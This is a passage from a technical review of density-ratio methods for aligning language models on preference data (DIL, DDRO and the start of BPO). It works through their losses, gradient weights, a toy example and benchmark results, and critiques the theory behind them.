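For example, LSIF uses $h(t) = (t-1)^2/2$, so $h'(t) = t-1$. The first two terms become $(r_l^2 - 1)/2$ and the last becomes $1 - r_w$, so the loss is $\tfrac12 r_l^2 - r_w$ plus a constant. The other two losses follow the same way. The gradient weights are $r_w h''(r_w)$ for the chosen response and $r_l^2 h''(r_l)$ for the rejected one.

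| Loss | Convex function $h(t)$ | Loss for one pair | Weight, chosen | Weight, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSIF | $(t-1)^2/2$ | $-r_w + \tfrac12 r_l^2$ | $r_w$ | $r_l^2$ |
| Cross-entropy | $t\log t - (1+t)\log(1+t)$ | $\log(1+1/r_w) + \log(1+r_l)$ | $1/(1+r_w)$ | $r_l/(1+r_l)$ |
| Unbounded KL (UKL) | $t\log t - t$ | $-\log r_w + r_l$ | $1$ | $r_l$ |

The cross-entropy loss is BCO's classifier loss with $\beta = 1$ and no shift, and UKL is the KLIEP loss. The weights at the three states from the Australian example are as follows, with the chosen response first.

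| State | LSIF | Cross-entropy | UKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 / 1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 / 1 |
| rejected down | 1 / 0.01 | 0.5 / 0.091 | 1 / 0.1 |
| both down | 0.1 / 0.0001 | 0.91 / 0.0099 | 1 / 0.01 |

All three losses are higher in "both down" than at the start, so unlike DPO, none of them treats displacement as progress. They differ in how strongly they counteract it. LSIF does little to restore a chosen response whose probability has fallen. It weights that response a thousand times as heavily as the rejected one, but the weight is still only 0.1, and it would be 0.001 if the chosen response had fallen to a thousandth of its starting probability. Such a pair would have little effect in a batch with other pairs. LSIF puts the most weight on chosen responses that the policy has already made more likely.

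UKL gives every chosen response a weight of 1, as supervised fine-tuning does, however low the response's log-ratio falls. Cross-entropy lies between UKL and KTO, with a weight that rises from 0.5 towards 1 as the log-ratio falls. UKL's constant weight is a drawback when labels are wrong, because it keeps pushing up a mislabelled response that KTO would give almost no weight once its log-ratio was very low.

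### The rejected term as an importance-weighted average

The factor $r_l$ in UKL's rejected term has an interpretation that goes back to importance weighting. Suppose, as the derivation requires, that the responses in this term were samples from the reference model. The average gradient of the term would be

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big] = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}\,\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

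Weighting by the policy ratio turns an average over the reference model's samples into an average over the policy's own samples. That average is zero because the policy's probabilities sum to 1 for any parameters. Only the chosen term would remain, so UKL with true reference samples would be supervised fine-tuning plus noise.

The rejected terms of the other two losses wouldn't vanish. LSIF's would average to $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r^2]$, which is smallest when the policy equals the reference model, so minimizing it would keep the policy close to that model. The cross-entropy term would average to $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log(1+r)]$, which is largest when the two are equal, so on its own it would push the policy away from the reference model.

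In practice, the second term contains rejected responses. Writing $\pi_{\text{rej}}$ for their distribution, the same algebra gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{rej}}}[r] = \sum_y \pi_{\text{rej}}\,\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{rej}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right].$$

So UKL is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses plus a penalty on the responses the policy generates. The penalty for a response is its frequency among the rejected responses divided by its frequency in the reference model's output. In the example, the penalty is 1.43 for "Sydney", 1.05 for "I don't know" and 0.65 for "Canberra".

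It makes sense for the rejected response's weight to shrink as its probability falls. A response the policy has almost stopped writing contributes almost nothing to the average penalty on the policy's output, so pushing it down further gains little. DPO's shared weight shrinks only when the margin grows, which can happen while the policy still writes the rejected response often.

The same factor causes a problem when a rejected response becomes more likely. If each of its 500 tokens becomes 1% more likely, $r_l$ is about 145. UKL then gives the response a weight of 145 and LSIF gives it a weight of about 21,000, while the cross-entropy weight stays below 1.

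### Rejected responses in place of reference samples

Xiao and colleagues give practical reasons for the substitution. They want to make rejected responses less likely, and they find that the substitution works well in experiments. They mention that the second term could use both responses in each pair, but they report no experiment comparing the options.

A ratio estimator finds the ratio between the distributions that its samples actually come from. With rejected responses in the second term, the unconstrained optimum is $r = \pi_{\text{chosen}}/\pi_{\text{rej}}$, so the policy would have to be

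$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{rej}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The values this formula gives are not guaranteed to sum to 1, but the justification for using the policy as a ratio estimate relied on the solution being self-normalised. In the Australian example, the formula gives "Canberra" an impossible probability of 1.04, and the three values sum to 1.29.

A real policy's probabilities must sum to 1, so training would lead to the policy that minimises the loss under that constraint. This policy depends on the loss, and the table gives it for each loss with these distributions.

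| Response | Imitation target | Unconstrained optimum | LSIF | Cross-entropy | UKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.675 | 1.040 | 0.844 | 0.773 | 0.784 |
| "Sydney" | 0.229 | 0.161 | 0.089 | 0.148 | 0.140 |
| "I don't know" | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.067 | 0.079 | 0.076 |

With true reference samples, all three losses would lead to the imitation target. After the substitution, they lead to three different policies, each of which favours "Canberra" more than the chosen responses do. The choice of $h$ now changes the target, whereas in the statistical setting it affects only how quickly and reliably the estimate converges. A user might well prefer the result, since "Sydney" is wrong and imitation alone would produce it too often. But DIL's benefit then comes from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses, and the imitation argument doesn't explain it.

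DPO avoids this difficulty because its margin does not constrain the overall level of the ratios. Xiao and colleagues derive DPO as a special case of their framework by using a contrastive estimator, which estimates $\log\rho$ only up to a constant for each prompt. The derivation also assumes that the rejected responses come from the reference model.

Using both responses as samples from the reference distribution would have been exact in the original RLHF recipe, where the reference model writes both, because the chosen and rejected distributions then average to the reference distribution. With the cross-entropy function, using both responses gives NCA's loss with $\beta = 1$. For any $h$, it makes the chosen response's weight fall to zero at $r_w = 2$.

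An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), introduced generalised self-imitation learning (GSIL), which learns from example answers alone, with no rejected ones. GSIL uses the same self-normalised solution with a logistic loss, but it needs no substitution because the model itself generates the responses for the second term. In the simplest form, with $\beta = 1$, the target is the distribution of the examples, which sums to 1. The paper also allows values of $\beta$ between 0 and 1, but the optimum then needs the density ratio raised to the power $1/\beta$, and the resulting target generally doesn't sum to 1.

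Real preference data depart further from the assumption than the toy example does. In UltraFeedback, which DIL's main experiments use, a variety of open and proprietary models wrote four answers to each prompt. The highest-scoring answer is the chosen response and a random one of the other three is the rejected response, so neither is a sample from the reference model. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) adds that the chosen and rejected distributions probably cover different responses. The ratio is infinite for any response that appears only among the chosen ones.

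*Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explicitly restates the assumption for agent tasks, where the model acts over many turns. Its training data comes closer to meeting the assumption, because the rejected examples are from the reference model. But they include only that model's failed attempts, which illustrates the second problem. A successful attempt can never appear in the second term, however often the reference model produces it.

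### Benchmarks and win rates

Xiao and colleagues trained fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B for one pass over UltraFeedback and tested them on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and maths. They used LSIF as the default loss and tuned the settings of the competing methods. The table shows GSM8K scores and the unweighted average over all six.

| Method | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, average | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, average |
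|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 28.1 | 33.3 | 46.3 | 38.1 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 33.0 | 38.7 | 37.9 |
| SimPO | 22.2 | 32.8 | 31.5 | 36.8 |
| KTO | 36.6 | 35.7 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| CPO | 33.1 | 33.9 | 46.9 | 38.8 |
| DIL (LSIF) | 32.2 | 35.6 | 49.0 | 40.5 |

DIL had the best score on every benchmark with Llama, but with Mistral, KTO did slightly better on average because of its lead on GSM8K. Some of DIL's wins are tiny. For example, with Llama it beat SLiC, another margin method, by 0.16 points on GSM8K, or about two of the test's 1,319 problems. The results have no error bars. Scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, were all between 1% and 5%, too low to tell the methods apart.

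The DIL paper attributes the method's gains to dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption and to stopping the fall in the chosen response's likelihood. The baseline results on GSM8K suggest a simpler explanation, that training directly on the chosen responses may be enough to protect arithmetic, even without a density-ratio estimator. CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) and SLiC add a supervised term on the chosen responses to a margin loss, and both scored above the fine-tuned model on GSM8K. SLiC scored 33.7 on Mistral and 48.8 on Llama. DPO and SimPO lack such a term, and their scores fell on both models.

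The second set of experiments used Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuned on the chosen responses, as the reference model. GPT-4 compared each method's output with the reference model's output and with the chosen responses in the dataset.

| Method | TL;DR, against fine-tuned model | TL;DR, against chosen | Anthropic-HH, against fine-tuned model | Anthropic-HH, against chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | 57.6% | 69.3% | 59.4% |
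| CPO | 73.1% | 58.9% | 72.3% | 63.4% |
| DIL (LSIF) | 75.5% | 60.3% | 73.3% | 65.0% |

DIL scored highest in every column, and CPO came second in each. DIL also beat the chosen responses 60% and 65% of the time, whereas a perfect imitator would beat them about half the time. The reference model had already trained on the chosen responses, so the density ratio $\rho$ should have been close to 1, leaving little to learn by imitation. If that training was imperfect, imitation could account for part of DIL's gain over the reference model. The rest fits better with the contrast between chosen and rejected responses that the substitution introduces.

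### Length normalisation and the likelihood curves

In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues departed from the derivation of DIL by replacing each response's log-likelihood with its average per token, to avoid favouring responses of a particular length. If the reference model's log-likelihood is also averaged, $r$ becomes the typical ratio for one token. This keeps $r$ within a manageable range without a $\beta$ to tune, but $r$ is no longer a ratio of two probability distributions over responses.

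It also keeps the weights almost equal for much longer. For example, if both responses in the "both down" case have 200 tokens, the per-token ratios are 0.989 for the chosen response and 0.977 for the rejected one.

| Loss | Weights, whole response | Weights, per-token average |
|---|---|---|
| LSIF | 0.1 / 0.0001 | 0.99 / 0.95 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.91 / 0.0099 | 0.50 / 0.49 |
| UKL | 1 / 0.01 | 1 / 0.98 |

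The per-token weights leave out a common factor of 1/200. With per-token ratios, LSIF's weakness with fallen responses largely disappears, and so does the protection that all three losses were supposed to offer. In the second row of the entanglement table, the chosen response's likelihood stops falling when its weight is 1.6 times that of the rejected one. If both responses fall together, each of DIL's losses reaches that point when $r$ is 0.625, which is a fall in log-likelihood of 0.47 with whole-response ratios and 94 with per-token ratios and 200 tokens.

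The measured likelihoods are consistent with this. Xiao and colleagues plotted the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses while training Mistral with DPO, SimPO and all three versions of DIL. The chosen responses' likelihood fell least under DIL, while the margin over the rejected responses still grew. The paper accurately calls this the smallest decline in one place, but elsewhere it wrongly says that DIL prevents a decline. The comparison covers only one model and dataset, so it shows milder displacement only in that setting. The benchmark scores can't establish whether the milder displacement is why DIL did better.

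Xiao and colleagues compared the three losses on four benchmarks. Near-equal weights may also explain why the choice of loss made little difference on most of them.

| Loss | Mistral: BBH | MUSR | MATH | GSM8K | Llama: BBH | MUSR | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSIF | 43.6 | 44.1 | 3.0 | 32.2 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 4.7 | 49.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 45.1 | 43.9 | 2.8 | 33.1 | 49.0 | 47.4 | 5.1 | 49.4 |
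| UKL | 43.9 | 45.1 | 2.0 | 30.7 | 49.7 | 43.0 | 5.0 | 51.0 |

BBH is BIG-Bench Hard, and MUSR tests reasoning over long scenarios. Cross-entropy has the highest score in four of the eight columns, UKL in three and LSIF, the default, in one. UKL, which puts full supervised pressure on the chosen response, has the highest GSM8K score on Llama but the lowest on Mistral, so the results don't consistently support the idea that this pressure is what protects arithmetic. Most of the gaps are one or two points, and only cross-entropy's lead on MUSR for Llama stands out.

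### A test on agent tasks

Zhao and colleagues at Alibaba, who were not part of the original group, ran a comparison using Qwen2.5-7B in two simulated environments, ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments). The chosen examples were expert attempts, and the rejected ones were the fine-tuned model's failed attempts. The scores are average rewards over five training runs, on task types in the training data ("seen") and on variations that were not ("unseen").

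| Method | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 70.7 | 83.6 | 71.8 | 61.8 |
| DPO | 75.0 | 86.6 | 69.1 | 62.8 |
| DIL | 73.6 | 88.8 | 71.9 | 63.7 |
| UKL, no turn weights | 75.0 | 89.3 | 72.3 | 63.9 |
| UKL with turn weights | 75.5 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 64.5 |

DIL beat DPO in three of the four columns. It never scored below the fine-tuned model, whereas DPO did on familiar ScienceWorld tasks. The reported variation between runs of the UKL versions was 0.5 to 1.4 points, so DIL's leads of 2.2 and 2.8 points over DPO are more convincing than its lead of 0.9. Zhao and colleagues' own method, in the last row, raises each turn's policy ratio to a power that is larger when the reference model was less confident, so that training concentrates on likely mistakes and has little effect on the correct steps in a failed attempt.

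They also plotted the margin between chosen and rejected attempts, which stayed smaller under their method than under DPO. They attribute the smaller margin to the turn weights. However, UKL's rejected weight shrinks as $r_l$ falls, which would tend to have the same effect. Separating the two effects would require a curve for UKL without turn weights.

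## Estimating the ratio of rejected to chosen without a preference model, May 2025

DIL's derivation calls for samples from the reference model, but its losses use rejected responses instead. In May 2025, Higuchi and Suzuki published direct density ratio optimisation (DDRO), whose derivation includes bad responses because it treats the reference model's output as a mixture of good and bad ones. They presented it that July at ICML, a machine learning conference. DDRO estimates how much more common each response is among the bad responses than among the good ones, and it works with unpaired labels.

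### Preferences that no score can fit

Higuchi and Suzuki object to the Bradley-Terry model because real preferences can run in a cycle. Suppose labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by two to one. Three reasonable people can produce this result with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the differences $s_A - s_B$, $s_B - s_C$ and $s_C - s_A$ would each have to equal $\log 2$, or about 0.69. But the three differences always sum to zero, so no scores fit these preferences.

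A Bradley-Terry fit returns scores anyway. If a model writes A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and labellers compare pairs of its responses, the best fit ranks C first, A second and B last. It predicts that C beats B about 58% of the time, but two-thirds of labellers prefer B, and more labels make the prediction more precise without correcting it.

Higuchi and Suzuki instead want a policy that converges to $p_{\text{good}}$, the distribution of good responses, as the data grow, which they call statistical consistency. This distribution exists even if no scores do. If the preferred response in each pair above counts as good, A makes up 52% of the good responses, B 27% and C 21%.

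That definition of consistency requires the policy to match $p_{\text{good}}$, whether or not the Bradley-Terry model holds. DPO fails this test even in the Australian example, where the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, because with $\beta = 1$ and unlimited data it would answer "Canberra" more often than the chosen responses do. Most users would prefer DPO's policy. The cycle is a real problem for Bradley-Terry, but failing to recover $p_{\text{good}}$ is a fault only if the aim is to reproduce the good responses, including the incorrect ones.

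### The mixture assumption

DDRO replaces the assumption about preferences with one about the reference model:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = t\,p_{\text{good}}(y \mid x) + (1-t)\,p_{\text{bad}}(y \mid x).$$

The share $t$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The equation holds if someone samples responses from the reference model and labels a fraction $t$ of them good and the rest bad. Dividing by $p_{\text{good}}$ and rearranging gives

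$$\frac{p_{\text{bad}}}{p_{\text{good}}} = \frac{1}{1-t}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{good}}} - t\right).$$

The policy is supposed to become $p_{\text{good}}$, so Higuchi and Suzuki put $\pi_\theta$ in its place. The fraction in the bracket is then $1/r$, and the model of the ratio is

$$\hat g = \frac{1/r - t}{1-t}, \qquad \text{or } \hat g = \frac{2}{r} - 1 \text{ when } t = \tfrac12.$$

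With equal shares, a response whose probability hasn't changed has an estimated ratio of 1, so it is as common among the bad responses as among the good ones. The estimated ratio is 19 for a response whose probability has fallen to a tenth of its reference value, and 0 for one whose probability has doubled.

This avoids a problem with DIL, where the reference probabilities times the estimated ratios didn't sum to 1. In the Australian example, the chosen and rejected distributions average to the reference distribution, so the assumption holds with $t = 1/2$. "Sydney" makes up 57.1% of the rejected responses and 22.9% of the chosen ones, a ratio of 2.49. Solving $2/r - 1 = 2.49$ gives $r = 0.573$. Multiplying that by the reference probability of 0.4 gives 0.229, which matches Sydney's share of the chosen responses.

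Real data often violate the assumption, which implies that no response can be more than $1/t$ times as common among the good responses as in the reference model's output. If a stronger model wrote the good responses, they may be many orders of magnitude more likely under that model than under the reference. The usual supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses creates a different mismatch. It makes the reference model resemble $p_{\text{good}}$, so a mixture that is half bad describes it poorly. Fine-tuning on all the labelled responses, as Ren and Sutherland did to reduce squeezing, should bring the reference model closer to the mixture.

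The share also has to be the same for every prompt. It isn't in UltraFeedback, where Jung and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gets the top score much more often on chat prompts than on factual questions. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* tested DDRO on GPT-3.5 responses from that dataset with $t$ set to 0.39, the fraction of good examples in the data, for every prompt.

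*NFT* (2025), a method for maths reasoning from the same month, uses the same mixture but estimates the share separately for each question. The assumption is safer there because the model being trained generates the answers, each answer is either correct or not, and the share is how often the model gets that question right.

### Fitting a model of the bad responses

The loss is the logistic one, with bad responses in the numerator of the ratio and good ones in the denominator:

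$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DDRO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\log(1+\hat g)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[\log(1+1/\hat g)\big].$$

It is easier to see what this does after rearranging the mixture assumption to define

$$q_\theta = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}} - t\,\pi_\theta}{1-t}.$$

This is what remains of the reference model once the policy's share has been taken out, and it serves as an implied model of the bad responses. The estimated ratio is $\hat g = q_\theta/\pi_\theta$, so $1 + \hat g = (\pi_\theta + q_\theta)/\pi_\theta$. When $t = 1/2$, the sum $\pi_\theta + q_\theta$ is always $2\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which training can't change. For one chosen and one rejected response, the loss becomes

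$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DDRO}} = -\log r_w - \log(2 - r_l) + 2\log 2.$$

The term $-\log r_w$ is the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen response. Since $2 - r_l$ equals $q_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the term $-\log(2-r_l)$ is also a supervised loss, which trains $q_\theta$, the implied model of bad responses, on the rejected response. Raising the probability of a rejected response under $q_\theta$ lowers its probability under the policy. But $q_\theta$ also has to sum to 1, which limits the effect of the rejected term.

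If the data contained only bad responses, the best $q_\theta$ would be $p_{\text{bad}}$, and the policy would stop at $2\pi_{\text{ref}} - p_{\text{bad}}$, which is $p_{\text{good}}$. In the Australian example, the policy would learn to say "Canberra" 67.5% of the time. Trained on the same data with DIL's UKL loss, it would end up answering "Canberra" every time, because the loss's rejected term is lowest when the policy writes only the response with the smallest penalty. *NFT* proves a similar result, that with unlimited data and model capacity, fitting the implied negative model to wrong answers trains the policy to give right ones.

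Differentiating with respect to each log-likelihood gives the gradient weights. The chosen response's weight is 1. For the rejected response, the derivative of $-\log(2-r_l)$ with respect to $r_l$ is $1/(2-r_l)$, and multiplying by $r_l$ converts it to a derivative with respect to $\log r_l$. The weights are therefore

$$1 \quad \text{(chosen)}, \qquad \frac{r_l}{2-r_l} \quad \text{(rejected)}.$$

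The upward and downward pushes on "Sydney" balance. It appears among the good responses 22.9% of the time, where each upward push has a weight of 1, and among the bad ones 57.1% of the time, where each downward push has a weight of 0.40 at $r = 0.573$. Multiplying frequency by weight gives 0.229 in both cases, so "Sydney" stays where it is.

A displaced chosen response keeps its full weight under this loss, as it does in supervised fine-tuning. The loss rises from 1.39 at "start" to 3.00 at "both down", and it grows without limit as the chosen response's probability falls further.

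### Gradient spikes

The rejected weight has a serious defect in that it grows without bound as $r_l$ approaches 2. It is 1 at the start, 19 when $r_l$ reaches 1.9, and 199 at 1.99, and it is undefined at 2. Beyond 2, the implied model would give the response a negative probability, and the loss would require the logarithm of a negative number.

The ratio for a 500-token rejected response reaches the limit of 2 if each token becomes just 0.14% more likely. The limit is $1/t$, so a smaller share $t$ raises it, but at $t = 0.39$ it is still only 2.56, which the ratio reaches if each token becomes 0.19% more likely.

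Under the mixture assumption, the correct ratio for any response that ever appears among the bad ones is below the limit, but training can still overshoot it. A step that makes a chosen response more likely can also make a similar rejected response more likely, as in the third row of the entanglement table. If a rejected response comes close to the limit, its gradient can outweigh all the others in the batch. Higuchi and Suzuki observed gradient spikes during training, and the large weight on rejected responses near the limit is enough to explain them.

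Changing the convex function wouldn't help much, because the problem comes from how DDRO builds the ratio from the policy. With the same ratio model and $t = 1/2$, LSIF would give the chosen response a weight of $2(2-r_w)/r_w^2$ and the rejected one a weight of $2/r_l$. Both weights stay finite at 2 but grow without bound as the responses become unlikely. In the "both down" case, they would be 380 for the chosen response and 200 for the rejected one.

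### What the smoothing changes

Higuchi and Suzuki's remedy was to pass each response's loss $u$ through the function $S(u) = \log\sigma(u)$. $S$ rises with $u$, so reducing a response's original loss still reduces its transformed loss, but $S$ flattens out when $u$ is large. The old gradient weight is multiplied by the slope of $S$, which is $1/(1+e^u)$.

For the chosen response, $u = \log(2/r_w)$, so the slope is $r_w/(r_w+2)$. For the rejected one, $u = \log\big(2/(2-r_l)\big)$ and the slope is $(2-r_l)/(4-r_l)$. The factor $2 - r_l$ cancels the one that caused the spikes, leaving these weights:

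$$\frac{r_w}{r_w+2} \quad \text{(chosen)}, \qquad \frac{r_l}{4-r_l} \quad \text{(rejected)}.$$

The table compares the two versions at the three states, with the chosen response first.

| State | DDRO, unsmoothed | DDRO, smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| start | 1 / 1 | 0.33 / 0.33 |
| rejected down | 1 / 0.053 | 0.33 / 0.026 |
| both down | 1 / 0.0050 | 0.048 / 0.0025 |

At $r_l = 1.9$, the smoothed loss reduces the rejected weight from 19 to 0.90. But it also changes the chosen weight, which didn't need fixing. In the "both down" case, the chosen weight drops from 1 to 0.048, about half of what DPO gives that response. For a chosen response at a thousandth of its starting probability, the weight is 0.0005. Like KTO, the smoothed loss has little effect on the chosen responses whose probability has fallen most.

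The loss values tell the same story. Using $\log\sigma(\log v) = \log\big(v/(1+v)\big)$, the smoothed loss simplifies to

$$-\log(2+r_w) - \log(4-r_l) + 2\log 2.$$

The smoothed loss is −0.81 at the start and −0.74 in "both down". Even if the probabilities of both responses fell to zero, it would rise only to −0.69, which is 0.12 above its starting value. The unsmoothed loss penalises displacement without limit.

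If a program computes the loss in the order Higuchi and Suzuki define it, a ratio $r_l$ above the limit of 2 still produces the logarithm of a negative number. Most software returns this as "not a number", which ruins the update unless the program catches it. If the program uses the simplified formula, the loss remains defined up to $r_l = 4$, but the weight spikes again just below that, reaching 39 at 3.9. Higuchi and Suzuki don't say how their code handles such ratios, and their paper doesn't link to a code repository.

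A more basic difficulty is that the smoothed loss has a different minimum. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* makes this objection in general terms, noting that the change to the objective may break the link with DDRO's theory. With $t = 1/2$ the size of the discrepancy can be worked out. Let $r^*$ be the correct ratio, $p_{\text{good}}/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Then $p_{\text{good}}$ is $r^*\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_{\text{bad}}$ is $(2-r^*)\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the upward and downward pushes balance when

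$$\frac{r^*}{r+2} = \frac{2-r^*}{4-r}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad r - 1 = 3(r^*-1).$$

The smoothed loss triples every departure from the reference model. Where the correct ratio $r^*$ is 1.1, the policy settles at 1.3, however much data it is trained on. If $r^*$ is below two-thirds, as it is for "Sydney", the formula gives a negative ratio, so the response's probability goes to zero and the probabilities of the other responses adjust.

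| Response | Reference | DDRO's target | Minimum of the smoothed loss | RLHF's best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.934 | 0.846 |
| "Sydney" | 0.4 | 0.229 | 0 | 0.092 |
| "I don't know" | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.066 | 0.062 |

A user would probably prefer the smoothed policy to the consistent one, since the smoothed policy never gives the wrong answer. But it isn't the distribution of good responses, so the method Higuchi and Suzuki ran is not the one they proved consistent.

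DDRO's full objective also includes a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* points out that Higuchi and Suzuki left this penalty out of the gradient calculation to keep training stable. The penalty therefore has no effect on the policy and cannot restrain this exaggeration. The later paper's training curves show DDRO moving a long way from the reference model.

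### The error bound and its constants

The consistency theorem applies to the unsmoothed loss. For a policy $\hat\pi$ trained on $N$ good and $M$ bad responses, it says that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[(\hat\pi - p_{\text{good}})^2\big]\Big] \le \frac{2(1-t)^2}{t^2 m^2 \mu}\Big[\inf_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta) + 4\,(L_1 + G L_2)(R_N + R_M)\Big].$$

The left-hand side is the expected squared error in the policy's probabilities, averaged over good responses. On the right, $\inf_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)$ is the smallest Bregman error any setting of the parameters can reach, which is zero if the model can express $p_{\text{good}}$. $R_N$ and $R_M$ are Rademacher complexities, which measure how well the model could fit random noise in samples of size $N$ and $M$. They usually shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ and $1/\sqrt{M}$, so quadrupling the data halves that part of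 the bound.

The bound's constants determine whether it is informative for a real training run. The worst is $m$, the smallest probability that $p_{\text{good}}$ gives to any good response. If a good response has 500 tokens, each with a probability of one half, $m$ is at most $2^{-500}$ and $1/m^2$ is at least about $10^{301}$. The error on the left side of the bound can't exceed 1 under any policy, so no conceivable amount of data would make the bound informative.

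The other constants depend on the ratio. $G$ is its largest true value, $\mu$ is the smallest second derivative of the convex function $f$, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ bound how steeply the two parts of the Bregman loss change with the estimate. For the logistic loss, the second derivative at an estimate $\hat g$ is $1/\big(\hat g(1+\hat g)\big)$. It goes to zero as the estimate grows, which would make $\mu$ zero, and to infinity as the estimate nears zero, which would make $L_2$ infinite. The bound is therefore finite only if the estimates are bounded above and stay away from zero. An estimate near zero corresponds to a policy ratio near 2, where the gradients spike, so the theorem has to exclude that region.

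Even a small error on the left-hand side wouldn't guarantee a good policy. If $p_{\text{good}}$ spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 responses, a policy that never produces any of them has a squared error of one in a million. The theorem shows that DDRO's unsmoothed loss has the right answer in the limit, but it gives no reason to expect a good policy from any particular dataset.

### Test results

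Higuchi and Suzuki report in their abstract that DDRO performs better than existing methods. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* later compared DDRO with KTO on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to judge how often a policy's answers beat a baseline's. DDRO scored well above KTO on Llama 3 8B but about the same on two smaller Qwen models.

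Both papers used the smoothed loss, so their scores aren't evidence for or against statistical consistency. A lead over DPO would also be hard to attribute to density ratios, because DPO's loss compares two responses, while DDRO's loss scores each response separately. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms Are a Blur* (Gorbatovski et al., 2025) compared several direct methods and concluded that this distinction matters more than the particular loss or implicit reward.

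### What the bad responses add

Supervised fine-tuning on the good responses is also consistent in Higuchi and Suzuki's sense. Its loss is the forward KL divergence plus a constant, so it is smallest when the policy equals $p_{\text{good}}$. It doesn't need a Bradley-Terry model, a mixture assumption, a share or bad responses. Consistency gives DDRO an advantage over DPO and KTO, but not over supervised fine-tuning, which is simpler.

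Bad responses can make estimates about the good ones more precise. Suppose we want to know how often "Canberra" appears among the good responses in the Australian example. A sample of 1,000 good responses gives an estimate of about 67.5%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. A sample of 1,000 bad responses gives an estimate of about 32.5% for the bad ones, with the same standard error. Since the two shares must average to the reference model's 50%, the bad sample also gives a second estimate of the share among good responses. Combining the two estimates reduces the standard error to about 1 point, as if we had sampled 2,000 good responses. This could help a lot if good responses are scarce or expensive.

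The extra precision depends on DDRO assuming the right share of good responses. Suppose that only 40% of the reference model's responses are good, but DDRO assumes 50%. With the same good responses as before, "Canberra" now makes up 38.3% of the bad ones, so DDRO's estimate for the good ones would be 61.7%. Combining this with the good sample gives 64.6% instead of 67.5%, and more data wouldn't remove the error. Supervised fine-tuning has more random error in this case but no bias.

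Bad examples may also be useful because they can improve a policy beyond what it would learn from good examples alone. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024) has a theorem to this effect for maths solutions. Wrong solutions help identify critical steps, where the choice of what to write next strongly affects the outcome, and training on correct solutions alone does not prioritise these steps. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that during one critical phase of training, an extra negative example could improve accuracy ten times as much as an extra positive one. Plausible but wrong answers were far more useful than other negatives.

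The benefit may also depend on the stage of training. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) finds that in DPO, the push against rejected responses at first acts somewhat like a regulariser, restraining how the model changes. It shapes the model's eventual behaviour on unfamiliar inputs only later in training.

None of these results tests DDRO, and by design, its consistent version does not provide the kind of benefit they describe. Bad responses only help that version match the good ones more accurately. The smoothed version can go further because it no longer targets $p_{\text{good}}$, as its minimum in the Australian example shows. Comparing both versions with supervised fine-tuning on the same good responses would show how much each gains from the bad ones.

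## Ratio losses that keep the pairwise margin, from May 2025

DIL and DDRO weight the chosen and rejected responses differently because each estimates a ratio for a single response. In the same month as DDRO, Kim and colleagues introduced Bregman preference optimisation (BPO), which applies the same Bregman divergences to whole pairs. BPO is also a density-ratio estimator, but it gives the two responses equal weights.

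### The ratio of two outcomes

Suppose labellers compare "Canberra" with "Sydney" many times. With the rewards from the Australian example (2 and 0), the Bradley-Terry model says they pick "Canberra" 88.1% of the time and "Sydney" 11.9%. BPO estimates the ratio of these two outcomes, 0.119/0.881 = 0.135. In general, the true ratio and the policy's estimate of it are

$$R_{\text{data}} = \frac{p(y_l \succ y_w \mid x)}{p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)}, \qquad R = \left(\frac{r_l}{r_w}\right)^{\beta}.$$

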